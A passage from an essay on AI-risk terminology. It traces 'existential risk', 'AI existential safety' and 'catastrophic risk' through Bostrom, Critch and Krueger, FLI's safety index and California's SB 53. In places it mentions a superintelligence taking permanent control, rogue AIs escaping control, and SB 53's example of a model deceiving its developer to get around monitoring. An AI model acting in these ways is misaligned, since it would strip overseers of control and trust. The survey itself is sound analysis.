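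It also mattered who was discussing existential risk. The Singularity Institute and LessWrong had been concerned with AI from the start, and not everyone there thought this was justified. The post *Against "AI risk"* asked why they worried so much about a sudden AI disaster and apparently much less about biotechnology, nanotechnology or a highly destructive war. It said it was strange to assume, before beginning the analysis, that the main risks had to involve AI.

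Word Spy's later examples also associate the term with a group of people. A 2012 LessWrong post on reducing existential risk from AI lists liking "the community of people who are doing it already" as one reason someone might want to reduce "x-risk". In 2014 Jaan Tallinn, a donor who helped start CSER and the Future of Life Institute, spoke of an "X-risk ecosystem" in an article about whether AI is a threat. A 2015 report on a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, complained that X-risks had dominated the event.

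The everyday meaning of "x-risk" narrowed toward AI around the time "AI safety" was widening. The older sense survives in Moynihan's book *X-Risk*, a history of how people came to realize that humanity could die out, much of which is about fossils and astronomy. The narrowing was convenient for someone who wanted to name extinction from AI, but it meant that a listener who disliked the people associated with the term might dismiss the risk along with them.

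### Extinction only, or anything at stake

Many readers take "existential risk" to mean only extinction. Word Spy defines x-risk that way, and so does the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* reproduces. The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which omits the second half of Bostrom's definition. A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the Act's.

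Specialists also use "existential risk" to mean extinction risk. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* considers existential risks only where they bear on extinction, and says it may therefore use the two terms interchangeably. Critics of the worry often use the term this way too. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) discusses the danger of a rogue superintelligence that kills everyone. They write that AI could also break down "our social fabric and democracy", but that such risks "may not be existential". By Bostrom's definition, that would depend on whether anyone could ever repair the damage, which they don't discuss.

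The Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk* (Bloom, Pace and colleagues) keeps closer to the original meaning. It treats "x-risk" as a synonym and lists permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction. But the abbreviation probably encourages the narrower reading of extinction alone, since the "x" could just as easily stand for "extinction".

People who wanted a word for extinction alone might welcome this misreading. The ordinary use of "existential" suits them less, because people also apply the word to things other than extinction. Dictionary.com made it the Word of the Year for 2019, and *From existential threats to existential choices* (2019), its announcement, gives examples. Joe Biden called President Trump "literally an existential threat to America", and searches for the word rose by more than 1,000%. Mark Zuckerberg used it to describe a proposal to break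 up large technology companies such as Facebook. Michel Barnier, the European Union's Brexit negotiator, saw an "existential crisis" in Britain, and film reviewers saw one in Forky, a toy in *Toy Story 4* who is made from a plastic spork and believes he is trash.

These speakers were using "existential" in its ordinary sense, not diluting Bostrom's term. According to Dictionary.com, the word has meant "of or relating to existence" since the late 1600s, and a firm, a profession or a democracy can stop existing too. Bostrom gave the whole phrase a technical meaning that a newcomer can't work out from the words. Someone who hears that AI poses an existential risk has to guess whose existence is in danger, and a newspaper editor might reasonably guess that it means newspapers.

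### Slow harm from AI that already exists

Another challenge comes from scholars who know the definition well and think ordinary AI could meet it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* route, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, worldwide disaster. On the *accumulative* route, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may change the climate irreversibly.

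A story set in 2040 shows how this might happen. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have left people unable to agree on basic facts. Hackers have turned household devices into networks that can attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and citizens censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading systems have made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. The markets crash and riots begin, and no announcement can calm people because they no longer trust any source of information. Each government is too busy at home to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

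The argument is strongest on causes. A healthy society might survive the same blackout that would destroy a weakened one. If so, anyone who looks only for one all-powerful machine will miss the danger, because no system in the story is superintelligent and no single failure in it would be enough on its own. Kasirzadeh also argues that regulators who handle privacy, jobs and security separately won't notice the risks adding up, and proposes that they share data on how harms in one area affect another.

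The slow route conflicts with Ord's view, as Kasirzadeh quotes it, that a catastrophe is "a single decisive event". It fits Bostrom's definition, which depends on the outcome and not on how quickly it arrives. His 2002 paper has a category called "whimpers" for civilizations that lose what they value "gradually but irrevocably".

Kasirzadeh's argument is weakest on whether a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects, and answers that the modern world is far more connected, citing how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how trouble would spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Bostrom thought civilization would probably recover even from a complete collapse, and said that anyone who describes a permanent one should explain why recovery wouldn't happen. Kasirzadeh's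 scenario ends with irreversible collapse as a real possibility but doesn't explain this. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version, in which the accumulating harms lead to a *catastrophe* that need not be existential, and that seems much easier to defend.

Kasirzadeh still uses the term for a final disaster as large as ever, so the term hasn't been diluted the way "AI safety" was. But on this view, researchers who study deepfakes or unemployment could truthfully say they work on existential risk, and the term would no longer distinguish people who fear extinction from everyone else. Kasirzadeh would see that as an advantage, having argued that the usual division between social and existential risks is unsound.

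Present harms can be included without changing the definition. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's idea of a "risk factor", which makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or humanity less able to respond to one, but doesn't have to be one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might push them to build or use worse weapons. The paper suggests that rivalry over AI could also be a risk factor, because it could make countries less willing to cooperate and more willing to skip safety precautions. A researcher studying such a rivalry could then claim to study a risk factor, which is more modest and easier to support than claiming to study an existential risk.

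### Whether to keep the word for extinction

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 paper by a group of philosophers (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues), assesses the case that critics make in the popular press, but first proposes clearer terminology. It was often unclear whether "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" risks were different things, even though some definitions of "catastrophic" set a minimum number of deaths.

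Their examples come from both sides of the debate. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who fears that AI could cause human extinction, appeared to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. An overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used both "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying how they differ. Among the critics, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, switched between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Joy Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI* moved from lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence while criticizing the focus on existential risk.

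Swoboda and colleagues know that philosophers also count permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia as existential risks. They propose that the term should primarily mean the risk of extinction, because the present debate is mostly about extinction. This suits their own paper, which assesses arguments that are nearly all about whether AI will kill everyone. The change would also bring the scholarly meaning into line with the one in the US Code, which should reduce misunderstanding among non-specialists.

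The proposal's drawback is clearest in a case that people who fear AI take seriously, in which a superintelligence takes permanent control of the world and keeps humanity alive, perhaps as a curiosity, with no say in anything that matters. Under Bostrom's definition this is an existential catastrophe. Under the proposal it would need another name, and people who compare dangers might leave it out for lack of one. Swoboda and colleagues describe Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI as being about machines that disempower humanity, which ultimately leads to extinction, but the disempowerment would matter a great deal even if extinction never followed.

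The proposal would also give extinction a second name and leave the wider group without a common one. "Extinction risk" already exists, and people new to the subject can understand it immediately. The forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* describes the same confusion and, following Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, recommends that people who mean extinction just say "extinction". That seems better, because speakers would change only one word and could still use "existential risk" on the few occasions when they need to include lost futures.

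### Whose potential?

Some critics object to the wider definition itself, because defining the loss of humanity's potential requires a view of what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field defines existential risk by the loss of enormous amounts of value, and measures that value by utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions. Under these assumptions, the aim is the greatest total good, using technology to transform human beings is welcome, and people who may live in the very distant future count for a great deal. Cremer and Kemp say most people don't hold these values, so building them into a field that claims to speak for humanity is undemocratic. They would separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of what its future should be.

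Bostrom's 2013 paper counts some futures as existential catastrophes that many people would call magnificent successes. If humanity settled at a level of technology somewhat above today's and lived there in peace and comfort until the sun made the Earth uninhabitable, Bostrom would classify this as "plateauing", a kind of permanent stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe, because humanity never came close to technological maturity. He adds that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

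Bostrom anticipated part of the objection. In his 2002 paper, he concedes that nobody can identify every failed future without knowing what is desirable, but argues that some futures would count as failures under most reasonable views. One example is a small group using a superintelligence to impose its own narrow values on everyone forever. A person need not be a utilitarian or want to colonize space to object to that. In his 2013 paper, he explicitly leaves open which moral theory is right and uses a simplified version of one family of theories as an illustration.

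This reply works for tyranny but not for the peaceful plateau, where reasonable people disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. Someone who fears extinction from AI but doesn't want a posthuman future can use the term only by ignoring part of its definition, as many people do. Ord's shorter version, a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", leaves out Bostrom's reference to "desirable" development, but someone still has to decide which of humanity's possible futures it would be bad to lose.

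## "AI existential safety"

People who thought "AI safety" had become too broad could keep the term and add a word to it. In "AI existential safety", "safety" keeps its everyday meaning, and "existential", borrowed from "existential risk", narrows it to the worst cases. Someone who uses the longer name can agree that keeping a self-driving car on the road is AI safety and add that their own work is about something else. They also don't have to prove that the shorter name ever belonged to the people who feared extinction, which would be difficult.

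Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, built a long research agenda around the phrase "existential safety". Andrew Critch was then at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. It isn't clear that they coined the phrase. Their abstract and preface use it as though readers would already understand it, and Krueger has described people popularizing the longer name, "AI existential safety", not inventing it. "Existential risk" had been in print for 18 years by then, so somebody else may well have used "existential safety" earlier.

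### What Critch and Krueger meant

Critch explained the problem with the shorter name, "AI safety", on a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2020. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* transcribes his remarks. He said people who cared about extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. He wasn't sure this had been a mistake, since before 2018 it was hard to talk about bad outcomes from AI at all. But he had often heard people say that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety", which makes no sense to anyone who takes the words literally. He thought insiders had caused much of the confusion by giving an ordinary phrase a private meaning.

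Critch still thought the two kinds of safety had something in common. A car is safe while it stays within certain conditions, such as being on the road and not overheating, and humanity is likewise safe while it stays within the conditions in which humans exist. But a car crashes at one place and time, whereas AI could destroy humanity over years, through many systems that serve many people. The principles that keep large numbers of people from harming one another are usually called ethics, so Critch saw existential safety as partly like safety and partly like ethics.

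In the report, he and Krueger made three claims about the AI of 2020:

- It posed no existential risk, because it could do too little and people used it for too few things.
- It raised safety problems whose solutions might help later. A method that stops present-day autonomous vehicles from killing people might also work on far more powerful systems. If it doesn't, developers who trust it will have a false sense of security.
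- It raised problems that people don't usually count as safety, such as unfair or unaccountable decisions. If AI gains much more influence over the world, these could become matters of survival, just as badly governed human institutions can endanger the public.

The claim that present AI is too limited to matter is less convincing than it was. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. That is a long way from extinction, but Critch and Krueger's two-sentence dismissal of the question would no longer be enough.

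Existential safety also demands a higher standard than ordinary safety, because nobody can learn from an extinction. Critch (2020) gives an example in the November post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. Suppose people perform some operation with AI a million times, and each one could cause extinction. If the operations are independent and each is safe with probability *p*, the chance that all of them go well is *p* to the power of 1,000,000. For that chance to reach even 55%, *p* has to be about 0.9999994, which means one failure in about 1.7 million operations. That failure rate would be excellent for most machines, but here it gives humanity only slightly better than even odds of survival.

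#### Why they stopped at extinction

Critch and Krueger confined their report to extinction because they wanted a concrete outcome that nearly everyone agreed was important to avoid. They thought wider catastrophes mattered morally but would involve much more speculation. They also left out Bostrom's futures in which humanity survives but never flourishes, because including them would have meant arguing about which futures are bad enough. In their view, such futures "do not naively belong under the heading 'existential'", and leaving them out would confuse few readers. This relies on the same everyday reading of "existential" that frustrates careful users of Bostrom's term.

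On the podcast, Critch suggested calling the other very bad outcomes "societal-scale risks", so that people who work on them needn't argue about whether they are worse than extinction. Even what counts as extinction is unclear in some cases. *The Need for Better Terminology* asks whether humans would be extinct if they had all replaced themselves with digital copies of their minds. Still, people are much more likely to agree on what counts as extinction than on which lives are not worth living.

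Critch and Krueger also listed poor discussion of existential safety among the social conditions that make a disaster more likely, and described four ways discussion could go wrong. Too many false alarms could make the whole subject look unreasonable. It could become politically partisan, as climate change has. Researchers could come to fear that sharing what they know is dangerous, and stop working together. Or people could associate the subject with science fiction and take it less seriously than they should. They offered no technical remedy, but recommended paying attention to whether AI researchers feel comfortable saying what they think, and to whether the public and the experts agree.

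Critch complained about ambiguous vocabulary on the podcast, but it isn't on that list. The name "AI existential safety" probably makes two of the listed problems slightly worse, since "existential" sounds more like a false alarm or a film plot than "safety" does. It might help with politics, though. Opponents could link "AI safety" to disputes over biased chatbots because some of the work under that name was about bias, and it would be harder to do this with a name that refers only to survival.

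### A wider definition within months

In the November post, Critch defined AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity comparable to or greater than extinction in "moral significance". He called this slightly more general than the definition in ARCHES and fairly consistent with Bostrom's usage. He used "AI safety" to mean avoiding risks of any size, with existential safety as an extreme special case. Critch expected his definition of AI existential safety to have "reasonable staying power" as the term caught on, because it answers the obvious question of what the term has to do with existence.

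A permanent world dictatorship in which nobody dies falls outside existential safety as ARCHES defines it. The November definition includes it if it would be as bad as extinction, so people who disagree about how bad it would be will also disagree about whether someone trying to prevent it works on existential safety. Critch and Krueger had tried to avoid this argument in June. The advantage of the new definition is that it doesn't exclude a horrifying future just because some people survive it.

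In the same post, Critch also predicted that the meaning of "alignment" was unlikely to drift if the word meant getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants. He was right, since roughly this sense spread with ChatGPT.

He cared about the difference because he thought alignment would not be enough. He scored ten research areas on how much they help existential safety, and called the scores entirely subjective. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and accountability each got 8 out of 10. Computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, got 7, and fairness got 6. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of decision-making that MIRI specialized in, got 3. Preference learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants, got 1, though it is close to what many people would consider the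 core of alignment.

A scenario in ARCHES helps explain this ranking. Idealists set up companies that run without people, perhaps to make finance or supply chains more efficient. Other such companies go into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and sell raw materials to the rest. Eventually the companies can sustain and expand an economy with no humans in it. People then have nothing to trade for influence, and the resources these companies use up, or the waste they produce, could make the Earth unlivable. Nobody in particular is responsible, and each company might have done what its founders asked.

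Christiano disagreed in the comments on the post. He argued that giving developers better control over what their AI systems are trying to do directly reduces the risk, because the systems become less likely to do things that nobody wants. He added that firms, governments and markets could then use aligned AI much as they use people. Critch replied the following year that giving everyone a more powerful agent doesn't automatically make society healthier and might hasten a destructive outcome. He attributed the largest share of his estimated risk to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

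The name "existential safety" makes this dispute easier to discuss without settling it. It refers to an outcome and leaves the method open, so Critch and Christiano could both say they worked on it while disagreeing about what would help. If "alignment" is the name for preventing extinction, the claim that alignment won't prevent extinction sounds like a contradiction. *The Need for Better Terminology* gives a small example. Its author had assumed, without examining the belief, that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe, and began to doubt it after hearing Critch separate the two.

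Critch's scores also bear on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's worry that a separate field for catastrophe would favor insiders and neglect work on present harms. Critch scored the insiders' own topics near the bottom and fairness well above them. But Critch rated fairness research by what it might do for humanity's survival, so researchers who want to help people hurt by biased systems today might not feel very welcome.

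### Who took it up

The definitions spread first among people who knew Critch. On January 6, 2021, a former colleague at the Berkeley center recommended them in a blog post, *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021), to clarify terms that had several meanings or had changed over time. By 2023 the name was in use in academic history. Burden and colleagues put it in the title of a chapter, adopted the November definition almost word for word, and applied it to earlier writers such as Alan Turing, who died decades before anyone used the term. But they still described the chapter's subject in its opening sentence as AI and "global catastrophic risks", so the new name hadn't replaced the old ones even there.

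The Future of Life Institute did the most to establish the term "AI existential safety", largely by funding work under that name. Its fellowships in AI existential safety, named after the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, have supported doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers since 2021, according to its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. In a recent round, described in Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, students get five years of funding. At American, British and Canadian universities, this covers tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, with a further $10,000 for research expenses.

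The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) is unusually explicit about which research qualifies for funding. Research counts if it analyzes how AI could most plausibly cause an existential catastrophe, or if it could help reduce that risk to extremely low levels. It does not automatically count if it keeps autonomous vehicles from colliding, keeps software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race, or makes AI systems more capable in general. Much of the work that had broadened the meanings of "AI safety" and "alignment" falls into these categories. Such work can still qualify as part of a coherent plan for applying it to existential risk. This exception is reasonable because some of the work would help, but it also gives applicants who want five years of funding a good reason to write such a plan.

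The Future of Life Institute is less strict about who belongs to its *AI Existential Safety Community*. It lists more than 60 faculty members and describes them as researchers who want AI to be "safe, ethical, and beneficial", a description that must fit almost everyone in the field. It invites applications from professors "interested in free funding" for students and postdocs who work on existential safety. One member's guest post, on AI in education, discusses how to keep children safe online. The qualifier "existential" was supposed to exclude topics like this, though one post is weak evidence and its author may do other work that fits the definition.

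The qualifier "existential" was more useful for distinguishing Krueger from Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, who accepted the label "AI safety" but not "AI existential safety". Krueger doesn't say in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* why Gal declined the longer name. Gal may have doubted the danger, or just worked on other things. Either way, the longer name was still informative because a colleague could decline it, whereas by then hardly anyone working in the field would have declined "AI safety".

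#### A column of grades

Most members of the public who have met the phrase probably met it in a report card. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has graded companies on existential safety since its first edition, in 2024, when the heading was "Existential Safety Strategy", as UNU's *AI safety alert tech giants fail crucial safety test* (from the United Nations University) records. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas. These are the grades for current harms, for existential safety and overall:

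| Company | Current harms | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C |
| Meta | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry. The best grade was a D+, although the institute's two-page summary says only that no company exceeds a C-. No company scored above a D in the previous edition, in December 2025, according to The Independent.

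The table is a good argument for keeping the broad name and adding a narrow one inside it. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did about as well as anyone outside the top three on current harms but failed on existential safety, which a single grade for "AI safety" would have hidden. The grades are opinions. Each reviewer chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged the results. Four of the seven reviewers, including Krueger and Russell, also appear in the institute's existential safety community, so an F from this panel won't persuade someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

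The index also shows that the concern was not yet widely established, and the name even less so. Its methodology section notes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address strategy for existential risk. That section calls the area "Existential Risk Strategy", while the scorecard calls it "Existential Safety". Two of the four items the reviewers considered in this area, "Technical AI Safety Research" and "Supporting External Safety Research", omit the word "existential".

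Journalists' usage has varied more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) kept "existential safety" as the name of one category. The Independent's report switched between "catastrophic risks", "existential risk" and "existential safety" within a few paragraphs. In the headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), Meta, DeepSeek and xAI earned terrible grades on "an existential safety index". The headline writer may have meant only the existential safety category, but a reader would think the phrase described the whole index, which also covers watermarks and user privacy. That reading would dilute a term that was supposed to resist dilution, though only in a headline.

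### Objections to the qualifier

The most common complaint about "AI existential safety" is that people, even those who support the term, shorten it back to "AI safety". *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute*, a forum post that thanks the institute for setting up its community, describes the members as academics interested in "AI Safety and Alignment". The glossary in AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* explains that people sometimes use the longer name for dangers on the scale of extinction. The site, which answers newcomers' questions, still uses the more ambiguous "AI safety" for existential risks.

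Length must be part of the reason. "AI existential safety" has eight syllables, twice as many as "AI safety", and even Critch and Krueger shortened it to "ESAI" when they discussed how people talk about the subject. Length matters in conversation but much less in a grant announcement or a column heading, where the name has done best. Speakers can also easily restore "existential" after dropping it. If someone says "AI safety" and sees that a listener is thinking of cars, they can add that one word without explaining a new term or accusing anyone of taking over the old one.

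Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised other objections in October 2022, in the discussion of *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, Soares's post in favor of "alignment". Bensinger thought "existential safety" was better than plain "safety" but still made it sound as if the whole goal were to prevent bad things, which left out causing good ones. Bensinger also thought that adding "safety" might encourage people to misread "existential" as only about extinction.

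A commenter called ThomasW defended "safety" because it starts from the idea of AI behaving badly and causing harm, which makes it fairly easy to explain extinction as an extreme hazard. ThomasW argued that almost every AI researcher wants good outcomes, and that if asked to produce them, each will interpret this as whatever they already had in mind, whether a technological utopia or an image classifier that isn't racist. ThomasW also asked what a name is "except public messaging", and thought the message should be about avoiding an existential catastrophe. Another commenter, Aleksi Maunu, added that people with very different moral views can agree on safety but will disagree about what it means for things to go great.

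A future that is safe from AI disaster could still be bad. Maunu mentioned permanent surveillance that stops anyone from developing advanced AI, and a commenter called Linch mentioned economic stagnation, which would also prevent an AI disaster but be very bad in the long run. These examples show that safety can't be the only goal, but not that a field's name has to mention every goal. A name that did would be broad enough to include everyone's work again. Christiano had made much the same complaint about defining alignment as whatever leads to good outcomes.

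Whether Bensinger's worry about misreading applies depends on what the speaker means by "existential". Bostrom's usage covers more than extinction, so a listener who hears only extinction misses part of what a speaker who follows him means. Critch and Krueger used the word in June 2020 to mean extinction, so the same listener would have understood them correctly.

### "x-safety", "AGI existential safety" and "AGI safety"

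"AI existential safety" can be shortened to "x-safety" without losing the qualifier. Critch wrote of "x-safety enthusiasts" in replying to Christiano, and Krueger now uses "AI x-safety" to avoid confusion with the broader field. Newcomers can't guess what the short form means, so it works mainly among people who would have understood each other if they had said "AI safety".

Other variants change the first word. In the 2022 discussion, Greg Colbourn proposed "AGI x-safety", to exclude accidents with ordinary robots and small-scale harms. He then wondered whether "ASI x-safety" (for artificial superintelligence) would be better if people thought they could succeed by building an AGI that was safe but useless. Bensinger answered that nobody should choose a term because it might confuse researchers in a helpful direction. Colbourn thought the existing terms already caused confusion and a more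 specific name would reduce it.

"AGI safety" drops the "existential" and relies on "AGI" to suggest the scale. *Branding*, a post that prefers it to "AI alignment", says that engineers, politicians and military leaders nod and smile when they hear "safety", whereas "alignment" means nothing to them at first. The post also calls for a name that covers work that isn't exactly alignment, such as confining an AI or limiting how much it can affect. But an AGI could do small harms as well as enormous ones, and "AGI safety" doesn't distinguish between them. The term also leaves out AI that isn't generally intelligent, which Critch and Krueger argued could still threaten humanity if its effects on the world were at least as great as humanity's own and people couldn't stop it. They called AI that meets both conditions "prepotent", and their economy of companies without people would be an example.

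Colbourn eventually asked Bensinger for better options. Bensinger answered that "AGI existential safety" seemed to be the most popular of the relatively unambiguous terms for "making the AGI transition go well", and was fine to use until someone found a better one. That description is more hopeful than the term itself, which refers only to avoiding a catastrophe.

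## "Catastrophic risk" and the size of harm it names

Another way to stop a name from covering ordinary harm is to say how large the harm has to be. "Catastrophic risk" seems well suited to this because a speaker can attach a number of deaths or dollars to it. A threshold of ten million deaths, for example, excludes harms like offensive chatbot replies. The term also sounds more sober than "existential risk", and newcomers understand it at once.

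People who use the term need to say how much harm they mean, though, and mostly they haven't. Some people who say "catastrophic risk" mean the end of humanity, while others mean an incident that kills or seriously injures 51 people. People who feared extinction didn't invent the term and never had a special claim to it, so it is harder to say that anyone has diluted it.

### Ten million deaths

Richard Posner, a US federal judge, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. According to Parson's review *The Big One* (2007), Posner was concerned with risks that at worst could end advanced civilization, humanity or all life on Earth, so he left out earthquakes, volcanoes and natural pandemics as too small. He concentrated on asteroid impacts, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism, and a physics experiment that might crush the Earth into a ball about 100 meters across. He also considered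 superintelligent machines that attack or enslave people, but dismissed them because they would need decades of scientific advances.

In this sense, "catastrophic" is almost as strong as "existential", but Posner didn't always use it this way. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on a talk about the book, describes disasters that might kill tens of millions of people or wipe out the human race. In a later chapter on public policy, Posner (2008) also counted the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the flooding of New Orleans as catastrophes. The New York Review of Books quotes his definition of a catastrophe as "a momentous tragic usually sudden event" that brings "utter overthrow or ruin". This fits both uses, because the ruin could be of a city or of the whole planet.

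Posner wanted governments to weigh the cost of preventing a disaster against the expected loss, meaning the size of the loss times its probability. This works reasonably well for asteroids, because astronomers can track large objects and study past impacts. Parson gives an estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths a year, nearly all of them from the largest and rarest impacts. Most of the other risks have no such record. In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people judge risk, asked how anyone can know that governments are doing too little about these risks if nobody knows how big they are. Stating the size of a harm leaves out its probability, which is what much of the argument about AI concerns.

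Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, came closer to giving a number. They admitted that "global catastrophic risk" had no sharp definition and used it loosely for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would qualify, even if part of the world escaped it, but an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would be too small. They left the range in between vague because they saw no need yet for a precise cut-off. The tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, falls in that range, although Posner's chapter is in their book.

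The vague definition soon became more precise. In a review of the book, Baum (2009) wrote that Bostrom and Cirkovic defined global catastrophes as events that cause roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages, or more.

Bostrom and Cirkovic treated existential risks as an especially severe kind of global catastrophic risk. Milder global catastrophes have happened many times, including the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu and both world wars. The term "global catastrophic risk" sounds sober largely because it covers these precedents, whereas humanity has never gone extinct. They also noted that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be depends on how much weight one gives to people who might never be born. Philosophers disagree about that, but a foundation or a ministry can try to prevent a pandemic without taking a side.

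Their book already had a chapter on AI, which Baum said might eventually destroy humanity or, if it were friendly, protect humanity from all the other risks. The word "global" set the scale in their term. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 kept it, and uses the phrase for events that could significantly harm or set back civilization on a global scale. Writers on AI often dropped "global", much as people drop "existential" from "AI existential safety", which left a phrase that could also describe a catastrophe in a single building.

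### Why "catastrophic" suited AI

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) addresses a wide audience and sets no minimum size of harm. It describes events with "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people" and sorts them by cause: malicious use, competitive pressure to take risks, accidents inside organizations, and rogue AIs that people can't control. Despite the complaint by Swoboda and colleagues, the paper's introduction does separate "catastrophic" from "existential", keeping the latter for catastrophes from which humanity couldn't recover.

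A reader can accept much of the overview without believing in rogue AI. Its argument about engineered diseases, for example, doesn't require a machine with goals of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to make new pathogens, and add that the cost of synthesizing genes halves about every 15 months. They treat the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people who could make one, so if AI gives a hundred times as many people the skills, the risk rises a hundredfold. That proportionality is doubtful, because most people who could make a pathogen have no wish to, and the people AI would add might be more or less dangerous than those who can already do it. A title with "existential" in it might have put off some readers who could accept the overview's other arguments.

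The word "catastrophic" also lets *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* compare AI with industries that already have accidents and inspectors. Its examples of organizational failure include Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the space shuttle *Challenger*, and its remedies include audits and a stronger safety culture. The *Challenger* accident killed seven people, which is far too small a toll to indicate the scale of a catastrophe, but it is a good example of how organizations fail.

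Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, gave no minimum either. His examples of a major catastrophe were nuclear war, the launch of highly potent bioweapons, and human extinction, and he called even the tiniest probability of one unacceptable. He distinguished between people using AI as a weapon, causing harm with it unintentionally (as when a system discriminates against women), and losing control of it, then concentrated on weapons and loss of control. This is roughly the separation that others had wanted from "AI existential safety", but he had to explain it himself because readers couldn't infer it from the word "catastrophic".

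Funders, companies and legislators seldom explain why they prefer "catastrophic" to "existential", so the reasons are partly guesswork. For a funder, the term puts AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy, for example, long ran a grant program called "Global Catastrophic Risks". A company can test whether its model gives dangerous help with weapons, but has no test for whether the model will end humanity. Legislators need a harm that a court could recognize. "Catastrophic" probably also sounds less like science fiction.

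### Fifty people in California

California's legislators did put a number in the definition. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

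- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could easily have found elsewhere, and lawful activity of the federal government. It doesn't require deaths or injuries, so a cyberattack that only destroys $1.1 billion worth of property, including intangible property, is large enough.

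A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the number of people as more than 100, and a later Assembly analysis gives it as more than 50. The billion-dollar figure stayed the same. Neither the definition nor the legislature's findings mention extinction, although the findings do mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

Much of the law depends on this definition. Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They also have to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Any developer of a frontier model has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get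 around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A company might therefore have to file a report before any harm has happened.

### What the companies mean

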